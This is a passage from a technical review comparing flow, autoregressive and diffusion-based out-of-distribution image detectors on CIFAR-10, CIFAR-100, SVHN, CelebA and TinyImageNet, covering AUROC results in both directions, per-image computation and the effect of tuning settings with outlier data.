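The two detectors that reconstruct images fail on different outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, LMD has the best result of any detector on SVHN (0.992) but is close to chance on CelebA (0.557). DDPM-OOD does worse than chance on SVHN (0.390) and gets 0.659 on CelebA. When CelebA is the ID data and CIFAR-10 the outliers, LMD scores 0.989. This may be because the missing part of a face is easier to fill in than the missing part of a CIFAR-10 photograph, whichever dataset the model was trained on, so reconstruction error would be low for faces even when they are outliers.

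Typicality gets only 0.634 on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 because the two datasets overlap in total likelihood, a problem DoS avoids. WAIC and the likelihood ratio fail more broadly, averaging close to chance. Glow's uncorrected likelihood averages about 0.60 on the same eight pairs, so WAIC barely improves on it and the likelihood ratio does worse.

### Why results in both directions are needed

DDPM-OOD scores 0.390 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but 0.951 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. Reporting only the second result would make DDPM-OOD look like an excellent detector.

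The decomposition by Javid and colleagues explains why one good direction is weak evidence. For the single-pass reconstruction error, the average for outliers exceeds the average for ID images by

B + M,

where B is the difference in how hard the two datasets are to denoise, and M is the mismatch between their score functions, which is never negative. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of B. The mismatch becomes an average over the other dataset, M′, which is also never negative, so the difference is now

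−B + M′.

The two differences add up to M + M′, so they cannot both be negative. With ideal denoisers, the average error at any noise level must therefore be at least as high for outliers as for ID images in at least one direction. In the earlier example of one-number "images", the ID denoiser's errors were lower on the outliers by 0.19. With the roles swapped, the errors are 0.20 on the new ID numbers and 0.68 on the new outliers, so they are higher on the outliers by 0.48. The detector looks good after the swap largely because the new outliers are harder to denoise.

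The raw likelihood follows the same rule, with the difference in entropy replacing B and a KL divergence replacing M. The rule concerns averages, so it does not guarantee an AUROC above 0.5, but it does mean that one-way results are easy to misread.

Heng and colleagues list input complexity on Glow only with CIFAR-10 as ID data, where it scores 0.950 on SVHN and 0.863 on CelebA. Some of the missing results would probably be much worse, since Osada and colleagues measured 0.081 for input complexity with SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

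### The same detector on Glow and on diffusion

In the table by Heng and colleagues, the base model and the detector change together, so a difference between two rows could come from either. Dauncey and colleagues separated the two effects by running the same two detectors on both Glow and diffusion models. The first is the typicality test on single images. The second uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights, which indicates how much the model would change if it trained on the image. Training should have made these gradients small for familiar images and left them larger for unfamiliar ones.

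To compute the second detector's OOD score, they

1. find the gradient for one image;
2. compute its squared length separately for each layer, because a few layers with large gradients would otherwise hide the rest;
3. fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's value on held-out ID images;
4. add up the negative log densities of the new image's values under these distributions.

The table below shows their average results. The six pairs are those among CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. The 12 pairs also include those with GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, as either the ID data or the outliers.

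| Detector | Pairs | Glow | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 6 | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| Typicality | 12 | 0.743 | 0.721 |
| Gradient lengths | 6 | 0.879 | 0.831 |
| Gradient lengths | 12 | 0.900 | 0.780 |

The typicality test works about equally well on Glow and the diffusion model, and the gradient detector works better on Glow. The largest gap among the six original pairs is on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where the gradient detector scores 0.875 on Glow and 0.557 on the diffusion model.

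This comparison may be unfair to diffusion in two ways. Dauncey and colleagues used only the last denoising step as the diffusion likelihood, because the full ELBO took about a minute per image. They also suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers (1,353, against 276 in the diffusion model), since each layer supplies a measurement. Still, the results agree with those of Kamkari and colleagues, whose dimension-based correction worked about equally well on both families. A diffusion model does not seem to be a better basis for detection when the detector uses only its likelihood. MSMA probably does better because it measures the score function at many noise levels and keeps the measurements separate.

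### The missing autoregressive baselines

The table by Heng and colleagues contains no corrected autoregressive model. This matters most for the likelihood ratio, which Ren and colleagues developed on autoregressive models. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was 0.931 with PixelCNN++, but the table has only the Glow version, which scored 0.064. The table also omits input complexity on PixelCNN++, for which Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.929 on the same test.

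Later diffusion papers did not fill the gap. Barkley and colleagues copied the Glow results, and neither Shoushtari and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues list a corrected PixelCNN++ among their baselines. Goodier and Campbell included PixelCNN++ in their comparison but quoted published numbers. The 2022 paper *Shaken, and Stirred* ran both corrections on one PixelCNN++ architecture, using PNG as the compressor for input complexity, but it proposes an autoregressive detector and includes no diffusion models in its comparison.

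The published results allow only a rough estimate of how PixelCNN++ would compare. Osada and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional density to compressed size and likelihood, and they report results in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA, diffusion | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.967 |
| DoS, Glow | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
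| LMD, diffusion | 0.992 | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| Compressed size and likelihood, PixelCNN++ | 0.953 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| DiffPath, diffusion | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| SCOPED, diffusion | 0.814 | 0.971 | 0.893 |

PixelCNN++ falls in the middle of the diffusion detectors, so leaving it out could affect the ranking. Two tests are too few to predict how it would do on the other six far pairs, especially those with CelebA, where several detectors fail.

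The table also omits some stronger flow detectors, such as ROSE, from *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021). ROSE also measures gradients layer by layer but takes the largest value from a selected set of layers. In that paper's comparison on Glow, it performed best overall and never scored below 0.5, although the only ID datasets were FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

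### What the comparison supports

In the results collected by Heng and colleagues, the best corrected flow and the best diffusion detectors tie on far shifts. These results do not show a general advantage for diffusion, because the choice of detector matters much more than the choice of family. Far-pair averages run from 0.525 to 0.972 on Glow and from 0.768 to 0.968 among the diffusion detectors in the first table. But the tie depends on Glow results from a single team, and the Glow methods rank far lower in a 2025 table by Shoushtari and colleagues, where DoS averages 0.693.

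## Which side does better on near shifts?

Diffusion detectors have had the highest published results on near shifts since 2025, but mainly in one direction. EigenScore and DUO both score about 0.88 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the corrected flows in the same tables are close to chance. When the two datasets swap roles, both diffusion detectors drop to about 0.65. On far shifts, the best diffusion detectors and the best corrected flow are about level.

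### CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100

In 2024, no diffusion detector did well on this test, as the results that Heng and colleagues collected show.

| Detector | Base model | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved CD | Energy-based model | 0.830 |
| Input complexity | Glow | 0.736 |
| MSMA | Diffusion | 0.615 |
| LMD | Diffusion | 0.604 |
| DiffPath | Diffusion | 0.590 |
| Density of states (DoS) | Glow | 0.571 |
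| Typicality | Glow | 0.548 |
| DDPM-OOD | Diffusion | 0.536 |
| WAIC | Five Glows | 0.532 |
| Likelihood ratio | Glow | 0.520 |
| Input complexity | Diffusion | 0.519 |

Input complexity on Glow scores well above every diffusion detector, but much of its lead is probably an artefact. Serrà and colleagues computed the ID scores on training images, which raised the AUROC even for CIFAR-10's own test images to 0.618. If the OOD scores of training images, test images and outliers are all normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.736 puts the average CIFAR-100 image 0.89 standard deviations above the average training image, and 0.618 puts the average CIFAR-10 test image 0.42 above it. The remaining difference of 0.47 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.63, about the same as MSMA's.

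Improved CD, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an energy-based model and so belongs to neither group. It assigns each image a number called its energy, which is lower for more probable images. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. The table by Heng and colleagues includes Improved CD only with CIFAR-10 as ID data, so it is unclear whether the model does equally well on other tests.

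Shoushtari and colleagues reported 0.884 for EigenScore in 2025, and Javid and colleagues reported 0.876 for DUO in 2026. The difference of 0.008 is not meaningful with 500 test images from each dataset. Their tables also include results for the reverse test.

| Detector | Base model | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Diffusion | 0.884 | 0.652 | 0.77 |
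| DUO | Diffusion | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.77 |
| LMD | Diffusion | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.59 |
| Typicality | Glow | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.55 |
| DDPM-OOD | Diffusion | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.54 |
| DiffPath | Diffusion | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| Input complexity | Diffusion | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.51 |
| GEPC | Diffusion | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.50 |
| SCOPED | Diffusion | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.50 |
| DoS | Glow | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.50 |
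| WAIC | Five Glows | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.49 |

Averaging the two directions is useful because a one-sided score that ignores the ID data always averages 0.5, however good one of the results looks. EigenScore and DUO average far above 0.5, so their advantage on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 can't come only from CIFAR-100 images being harder for any model. Most of the other detectors average so close to 0.5 that the choice of ID data seems to have little effect on how they score images.

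Neither table includes the two detectors that led in 2024, Improved CD and input complexity on Glow. Shoushtari and colleagues list Improved CD as a baseline but give no results for it. EigenScore's margin over Improved CD is about 0.05, but the two results come from different papers with different test procedures. Its margin over the corrected flows that Shoushtari and colleagues did run is more than 0.3, which is too large to explain easily by differences in test procedure.

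The improvement seems to come from measuring how strongly the network responds to small changes in the noisy image. When Javid and colleagues tested DUO's two components separately on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, this sensitivity alone scored 0.861, while reconstruction error alone scored 0.601, about the same as LMD and DDPM-OOD. EigenScore, which relies on sensitivity at the network's output, works best with light to moderate noise. Its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.819 when Shoushtari and colleagues went from five noise levels to ten.

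Sensitivity may work here partly because many CIFAR-100 images fall between groups of CIFAR-10 images. A camel, for instance, shares features with both horses and deer. In the two-sheet example, outliers between the groups had high posterior variance even where their reconstruction error was low. However, nobody has shown that real CIFAR-100 images are arranged this way.

### Why the reverse test is harder

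Neither team explains why the AUROC falls by more than 0.2 when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. Javid and colleagues come closest when they remark that they expect ImageNet's variety to make outliers harder to separate. CIFAR-100 is also more varied than CIFAR-10, which could matter in at least two ways.

The first is coverage. Suppose a tenth of a broad dataset is indistinguishable from a narrow one, and the rest is completely different. With the narrow dataset as ID data, a perfect detector catches 90% of the outliers and does no better than chance on the other 10%, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With the broad dataset as ID data, every outlier looks like an ordinary ID image, and the AUROC is about 0.5. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share no classes, but CIFAR-100 contains buses, wolves and leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's trucks, dogs and cats.

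Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-100 models also do worse on far shifts such as SVHN, whose house numbers don't resemble anything in CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, DUO scores 0.839 against SVHN and 0.544 against CelebA, compared with 0.986 and 0.872 with CIFAR-10.

The second possibility is that the model is already uncertain about many ID images. CIFAR-100 has five classes of tree and five of people, so a noisy ID image is often compatible with several classes, and the additional uncertainty caused by an outlier stands out less. A test that Javid and colleagues ran for another purpose fits this explanation. When they rotated and flipped ID images, sensitivity rose by an average of 2.6 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 for CIFAR-100. However, a small rise does not always mean poor detection, since the rise was only 1.1 for SVHN, where DUO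 detects outliers almost perfectly.

A weaker choice of layer probably doesn't explain the drop on CIFAR-100. The layer that DUO selects does separate ID images from their rotated and flipped copies less well there, with an average AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.87 on CIFAR-10, but EigenScore has the same drop and doesn't select a layer. When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using CelebA images as example outliers, the result on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 was 0.645, no better than before. More noise draws only raised the result from 0.657 to 0.667.

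CIFAR-100 may also have too little training data per class. It has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 50,000 in total. A model that partly memorises its training images will score new ID images as more novel, which moves them closer to the outliers. Comparing a model trained on ten of CIFAR-100's classes with one trained on an equally large sample from all 100 would help to separate these explanations.

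### TinyImageNet

The next table gives the results with TinyImageNet as the outliers. Its last column averages them with the two CIFAR cross-tests.

| Detector | Reported by | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | Average of four near shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, tuned | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.849 |
| DUO | Javid and colleagues | 0.952 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
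| EigenScore, default settings | Javid and colleagues | 0.899 | 0.755 | 0.794 |
| DiffPath | Both | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.754 |
| LMD | Both | 0.592 | 0.558 | 0.580 |
| GEPC | Javid and colleagues | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| DDPM-OOD | Both | 0.570 | 0.457 | 0.527 |

Javid and colleagues describe DUO as the best detector on near shifts. It is the best in their own table, but Shoushtari and colleagues published a slightly higher average for EigenScore. The two EigenScore rows differ mainly on TinyImageNet, by 0.074 and 0.133, and are within 0.01 of each other on the CIFAR cross-tests. The tuned version of EigenScore benefits from validation outliers, so DUO's lead over the default version is the fairer comparison.

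DiffPath has the strangest results, separating TinyImageNet almost perfectly from either CIFAR dataset but hardly telling the CIFAR datasets apart. Javid and colleagues suggest that its path statistics happen to suit this particular shift. However, Heng and colleagues had measured an average of only 0.607 for DiffPath when CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were the outliers for CIFAR-10. They used a base model trained on ImageNet, which scored 0.580 on CIFAR-100 in their main experiments. If that figure also applies here, the result for TinyImageNet was about 0.634, far below the near-perfect 0.993. The two teams used different base models and may also have resized the images differently.

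### Fitting the density to classifier features

Heng and colleagues obtained the 0.607 on OpenOOD, a benchmark mainly for classifiers. The best of the four classifier-based detectors they listed, KNN, scored 0.907 on the same outliers. KNN takes the values that an image produces in a classifier's second-to-last layer (the features) and measures their distance to the features of nearby training images. Heng and colleagues suspect that near shifts suit classifiers because learning to separate classes requires fine distinctions, whereas a generative model can get a good likelihood without them.

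If they are right, a density model might do better on a classifier's features than on pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with a diffusion model. They fitted it to the training images' features from OpenOOD's classifiers, which are ResNet-18 networks trained on the ID class labels. They kept OpenOOD's data splits and outlier sets so that their results would be comparable with published ones. The method needs class labels, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of generative detectors.

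They computed three scores:

- The exact likelihood follows the deterministic path from the features to noise and includes the change in volume along the way.
- The end-point likelihood uses only the Gaussian density at the end of the path, like log p(z) in a flow without the volume term.
- The class-based score adds heavy noise to the features, and the network predicts the noise five times, once for each of the classifier's five most probable classes. The detector converts the errors to weights that add up to one, with larger weights for smaller errors. An image is suspicious if no class has a large weight.

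The next table shows the average AUROC on near shifts. In the first two columns, the outliers are TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset. For ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the outliers are two collections of other objects and species.

| Detector on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.816 |
| Diffusion, end-point likelihood | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 |
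| Diffusion, class-based score | 0.877 | 0.795 | 0.809 |
| Diffusion, exact likelihood | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.553 | 0.507 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood of a diffusion model is a good OOD score once the model works on features, even without a correction for image complexity. But KNN does better in every column without a generative model, so the good results are probably due mostly to the classifier. On ImageNet-200, the likelihoods do poorly, and even a single Gaussian beats them. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes.

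They conclude from the lower rows that better density estimators detect outliers better. The evidence is mixed even on the CIFAR datasets, where a mixture of Gaussians detects fewer outliers than a single Gaussian, although it can describe the features more flexibly. The table also lacks a flow, so it can't show whether diffusion is the better density model for features. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander fitted flows to features in 2024, but Järve and colleagues note that this work doesn't compare them with the leading OpenOOD methods. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) also applies diffusion likelihoods to the features of pre-trained encoders and reports that they can match leading detectors.

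Scores on features also drop when CIFAR-100 replaces CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data. In one training run, the exact likelihood scored 0.869 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.731 on the reverse. The CIFAR-100 model gave noticeably different likelihoods to training and test images, so Järve and colleagues suspect overfitting. KNN, which has no generative model to overfit, also does worse with CIFAR-100 as ID data, so the cause cannot be specific to diffusion.

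On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the pixel-based detectors EigenScore and DUO come close to KNN (0.897) and the end-point likelihood (0.885), even though they use no labels. In the reverse direction, their 0.65 is well below even the exact likelihood's 0.731.

Labels are not always an advantage. On ImageNet-200, which Heng and colleagues call TinyImageNet, DiffPath scored 0.845, above KNN's 0.816 and above every detector that Järve and colleagues tested. DiffPath's base model was trained on ImageNet, the source of the ID images, which may have helped. Still, this result is unexpected if near shifts favour classifiers.

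### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues (2025) object to detectors built on classifiers. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. If an aeroplane happens to have the features of a cat, the network will confidently classify it as a cat. A detector that uses this network can identify when an image has unusual features or when the classifier is unsure, but neither is the same as the image coming from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch, and that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

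Järve and colleagues provide a partial defence of density. If p_I is the density of ID data and p_O the density of outliers, a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best possible OOD score is the ratio

r(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x).

If the outliers are spread uniformly, p_O is constant, and ranking images by r is the same as ranking them by low ID density. A density detector then has the highest AUROC any detector can achieve, even though it was trained without outliers.

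Near outliers, however, are concentrated around the ID data rather than spread uniformly. Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always transform the space so that the outliers become uniform, but constructing that transformation requires knowing the outlier density. In one dimension, the transformation is u = F_O(x), where F_O(x) is the share of outliers below x, and the density of the ID data in the new coordinate is p_I(x)/p_O(x), or 1/r(x). Anyone able to construct the transformation could therefore use the ideal detector directly.

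The developer doesn't know the outliers in advance, so every detector has to use a substitute test for whether an input is an outlier. Its performance depends on how often that test gives the right answer. KNN's AUROC of 0.897 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 shows that it often does, although this isn't guaranteed for other kinds of outlier.

Some of the disagreement on near shifts also comes from how the benchmark defines an outlier. CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data and CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, a detector loses accuracy whenever it treats a pickup truck as familiar. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the system's owner wants it to do with pickup trucks, which can't be determined from the ID images alone.

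## How much computation does each detector need per image?

Most corrected flow and autoregressive detectors need between one and five passes through a network to score an image. Diffusion detectors need from about two passes to 10,000, and the slowest takes more than three minutes per image. The number of passes (NFE) does not reliably predict the time per image. DUO needs 197 passes and DiffPath needs ten, but both take just under 0.3 seconds.

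### Flows and autoregressive models

One pass through Glow gives the log-likelihood and both of its terms, and several corrections need nothing else from the network.

| Detector | Passes | Other work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality, single images | 1 | One subtraction |
| Density of states (DoS) | 1 | Three density estimates |
| Input complexity | 1 | Compressing the image |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | None |
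| WAIC with five models | 5 | A mean and a variance |

Most detectors need little computation beyond their network passes. With 50,000 training images, the kernel version of DoS evaluates a one-dimensional function 150,000 times, which is far less arithmetic than a network pass. The passes for the ratio and WAIC go through separate networks, so they can run in parallel if all the models fit in memory. The dimension-based correction of Kamkari and colleagues needs far more computation, because it requires the full matrix of derivatives for a flow and several thousand passes for a diffusion model.

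PixelCNN++ also needs only one pass to compute a likelihood, although it takes 1,024 passes to generate a 32×32 image. Generation is sequential because the network can't predict a pixel until it has drawn the earlier ones, but when it scores an existing image, all the pixels are already known. For an image with three pixels a, b and c, the likelihood is p(a) p(b | a) p(c | a, b), and the network can compute all three factors at the same time. Its connections let each output depend only on earlier pixels, so a single pass gives the predictions for every position. The detector then looks up the probability of the actual pixel under each prediction.

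### Where the diffusion passes come from

| Detector | NFE | Source of the passes |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | A full sampling run for each of several attempts to fill the gap |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | Repeated rounds of small changes to many noisy images |
| Diffusion NLL | 1,000 | One pass per noise level |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | Sampling runs from a range of noise levels |
| DUO | 197 | Small changes to three noisy images, plus five reconstructions |
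| GEPC | 16 | Transformations at several noise levels |
| MSMA | 10 | One pass per noise level |
| DiffPath | 10 | One pass per step along the path to noise |
| SCOPED | about 4 | Two passes and two Jacobian-vector products |

DUO perturbs a noisy image in both directions along 32 random lines at each of three noise levels, which takes 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 passes. Computing its reconstruction error takes one more pass at each of five noise levels. Javid and colleagues suggest that Jacobian-vector products could reduce this computation. Each product takes about as much computation as one pass and would replace two, so the 192 passes could fall to the equivalent of roughly 100.

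The number of passes EigenScore needs depends on its settings. With five noise levels, 20 draws of noise at each and three directions, one round takes 5 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 600 passes, so 7,000 passes implies about 12 rounds. In the tuned version, Shoushtari and colleagues used one noise level for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and ten for SVHN vs CIFAR-100, which would take about 1,400 and 14,000 passes at the same number of rounds.

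Computing SCOPED's curvature term exactly for a 32×32 colour image would take 3,072 Jacobian-vector products, one per colour value. The random-vector estimate needs only one, so using two noise levels takes the equivalent of four passes. DiffPath avoids these products. Heng and colleagues note that computing the exact curvature would double the computation in each step and use much more memory, whereas the difference between successive outputs requires no extra passes.

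SCOPED needs four evaluations per image, while MSMA and DiffPath need ten. Barkley and colleagues describe SCOPED as needing an order of magnitude fewer evaluations than competing diffusion methods, which is true of DDPM-OOD and LMD but not of MSMA and DiffPath. A version of SCOPED with one noise level needs half as many evaluations, but its average AUROC on nine pairs is 0.884 instead of 0.893.

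### Measured times

Javid and colleagues timed six diffusion detectors processing one image at a time on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The last two columns are calculated from their measurements.

| Detector | NFE | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per pass | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 19 | 22 days |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 1.4 | 26 hours |
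| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10 | 10 hours |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 29 | 48 minutes |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 47 minutes |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 9 | 25 minutes |

A pass takes 20 times as long in DiffPath as in DUO, mainly because DiffPath has to run its passes one at a time. Each step starts from the point where the previous one ended, and processing one small image uses only a fraction of a GPU's capacity. DUO can prepare all its perturbed images before the first pass and send them through the network together.

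EigenScore's rounds must run in sequence, but the 600 passes within each round are independent. Each pass takes the same time in EigenScore and DUO, so DUO's 34-fold speedup comes almost entirely from needing 1/36 as many passes.

However, sequential steps don't fully explain DiffPath's time. DDPM-OOD also removes noise step by step, and each pass takes 10 milliseconds. At that rate, DiffPath would finish in 0.1 seconds. The other 0.19 seconds may come from a different network or from fixed work for each image, which takes up a larger share of the time when there are few passes.

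*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports times on a newer GPU, the H100. Its detector resembles DiffPath but takes five steps, and it scored a 128×128 medical image in 55 milliseconds. A reconstruction-based detector took 940 milliseconds for 100 passes. That is 11 and 9.4 milliseconds per pass, so NFE predicts the relative times well when both detectors run their passes in sequence.

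Single-image times matter for a system that must respond to each photograph as it arrives. A camera that takes one image per second could use GEPC, DUO or DiffPath, but DDPM-OOD would be too slow. For a large archive, the GPU can process many images together, so even sequential detectors keep it busy. If every pass took 1.4 milliseconds, DiffPath would score 10,000 images in two to three minutes and GEPC in about four. DUO would still need about 47 minutes, assuming that its passes already fill the GPU, and LMD would need about 39 hours. These are rough estimates, since the detectors' networks may differ in size.

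Running passes in parallel also takes memory. At 256×256 pixels, memory limited DUO's speed, so Javid and colleagues reduced the number of directions from 32 to 8, which lowers the count to 53 passes. The average AUROC was still 0.999 with human faces as ID data and with animal faces and microscope images as outliers.

Neither set of measurements includes a flow or PixelCNN++. Abdi and colleagues compare their detector's accuracy with Glow's but report times only for diffusion detectors. One pass through Glow may take more than a tenth as long as DiffPath's ten passes, because the Glow models of Dauncey and colleagues had about five times as many layers as their diffusion model, and layers mostly run in sequence. If time grew in proportion to the number of layers, a Glow pass would take about 50 milliseconds when a diffusion pass takes 10. DoS would then be about three times as fast as GEPC,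 but a measurement on the same GPU could easily change that figure.

### Do more passes buy accuracy?

What a detector measures affects its accuracy more than how many passes it uses. In the comparison by Heng and colleagues, MSMA has an average AUROC of 0.945 with ten passes, while LMD has 0.865 with 10,000. LMD is also the slowest of the six detectors that Javid and colleagues timed, and it has the lowest average AUROC of the six on their main benchmark (0.771, compared with 0.784 for GEPC and 0.897 for DUO).

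More passes might still improve a single detector by making its measurements more accurate. Heng and colleagues tested this by varying the number of steps in DiffPath.

| Steps | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.919 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.996 |

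The average falls from 0.931 to 0.910 when the number of steps rises from 10 to 50, even though smaller steps should give a better estimate of the path's curvature. Heng and colleagues suggest that combining several statistics makes this improvement less visible. That could explain a flat result, but not a drop of 0.086 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. The exact curvature seems to be a worse OOD score on some pairs and a better one on others.

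DiffPath does nearly as well with five steps as with ten, which weakens the case for SCOPED. On the nine pairs that both detectors share, five-step DiffPath averages 0.920 with five passes, while SCOPED averages 0.893 with the equivalent of four. SCOPED's remaining advantage is that the computations at its two noise levels don't depend on each other. Barkley and colleagues argue that this makes SCOPED much faster in practice than one would expect from its pass count, but their comparison table lists passes rather than seconds.

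EigenScore uses far more passes than it needs. When Shoushtari and colleagues increased the number of noise levels from five to seven and then ten, the average AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.823 and 0.808, probably because the added levels were noisier. Cutting the draws of noise from 20 to 5 required a quarter of the passes and lowered the average only to 0.832. Using one eigenvalue instead of three raised it to 0.840. With five draws and one eigenvalue, EigenScore would need about 580 passes instead of 7,000. The accuracy of that combination is uncertain because the experiments changed one setting at a time.

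DUO is similarly insensitive to its settings. Its average stayed between 0.892 and 0.901 when Javid and colleagues varied the number of directions, the perturbation size, the number of eigenvalues and the number of noise draws.

### Training and calibration

A detector also needs computation before it scores its first image. *GEPC* calls its detector training-free, and Javid and colleagues say the same of DUO, but this only means that the detector needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model. DUO still needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data, and DUO's creators list this requirement as a limitation when data are scarce or training is expensive.

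Some detectors need more trained models as the number of ID datasets grows. For the three ID datasets in the comparison by Heng and colleagues (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA), DoS and MSMA each need three trained models, the likelihood ratio needs six, and WAIC needs 15. DiffPath and SCOPED each need one.

Each new ID dataset still requires calibration. DiffPath fits its density on all the training images, which takes 500,000 passes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. This takes about four hours at the single-image speed, or perhaps 12 minutes in large batches. DUO calibrates on only 500 images, but to choose a layer it tests each image and four transformed copies at five noise levels, which takes about 800,000 passes in total. EigenScore standardises its scores using the mean and standard deviation of scores on training images. Scoring all 50,000 at 9.48 seconds each would take five and a half days,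 although a small sample should be enough.

Sharing one base model can lower accuracy. With SVHN as ID data, DiffPath averages 0.963 using the model trained on faces and 0.992 using one trained on SVHN. The choice of shared model matters more, since the face model averages 0.931 over all 12 pairs and the ImageNet model averages 0.850.

Abdi and colleagues found a much larger effect in medical images. They used some classes of blood cell as ID data and held out the others as outliers. A base model trained on ImageNet scored 0.597, one trained on the blood cells scored 0.886, and one trained on about 90,000 images of tissue slides scored 0.896. A model trained on several kinds of colour medical image scored only 0.775, so more varied training data doesn't necessarily produce a better base model. The models trained on blood cells approached the tissue model's score only at around 10,000 images.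 A hospital with fewer images would probably get better detection from the existing tissue model than from training its own.

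## How much of the accuracy comes from choices made with outlier data?

Before a diffusion detector can score an image, a developer has to choose the base model, the noise levels, the layer, the number of steps and the way of combining measurements. A researcher can try many settings on a benchmark and publish the one with the highest AUROC. Developers can't choose settings this way for a deployed system, because computing an AUROC requires outliers and nobody knows which ones will appear in deployment.

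Choosing settings by test AUROC inflates a result in two ways. First, the best score is partly luck. If ten settings all have a true AUROC of 0.80, with independent sampling errors of 0.014 (typical for 500 images per dataset), the best of the ten will score about 0.82 on average. Second, the best setting often depends on the kind of outlier, so the choice uses information about the test outliers. Tuning on separate images removes the luck, but it still uses this information if those images come from the same dataset as the test outliers.

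The next table shows how much outlier data improved average AUROC. The gains for DUO's weight and DiffPath's steps come from taking the best published result for each pair. The averages cover different sets of pairs, so only the gains can be compared between rows.

| Detector | Setting | Default | Chosen with outliers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPED, one noise level | Noise level | 0.884 | 0.944 | 0.060 |
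| EigenScore | Noise levels and averaging method | 0.834 | 0.869 | 0.035 |
| DUO | Layer and noise levels | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.023 |
| DUO | Weight of the reconstruction error | 0.897 | 0.919 | 0.022 |
| DiffPath, face model | Number of steps | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.007 |

### SCOPED's noise levels

Barkley and colleagues calculated what SCOPED would score if it used the best of ten noise levels for each dataset pair. They call this version an oracle and present it as an upper bound that is unreachable in practice. Its average AUROC is 0.944, compared with 0.892 for the standard detector, which uses two fixed levels. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, a near shift, using the best level raises the AUROC from 0.477, slightly below chance, to a fairly good 0.768.

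A developer might have some outliers, but of a different kind from those the detector will encounter. The results for single noise levels show what would happen then. The last column of the next table uses the noise level with the highest average AUROC on the other two outlier sets. Higher level numbers mean more noise.

| Outliers, with CIFAR-10 as ID data | Fixed level (300) | Best level for these outliers | Best level for the other two sets |
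|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.774 | 0.964 (level 200) | 0.667 (level 1) |
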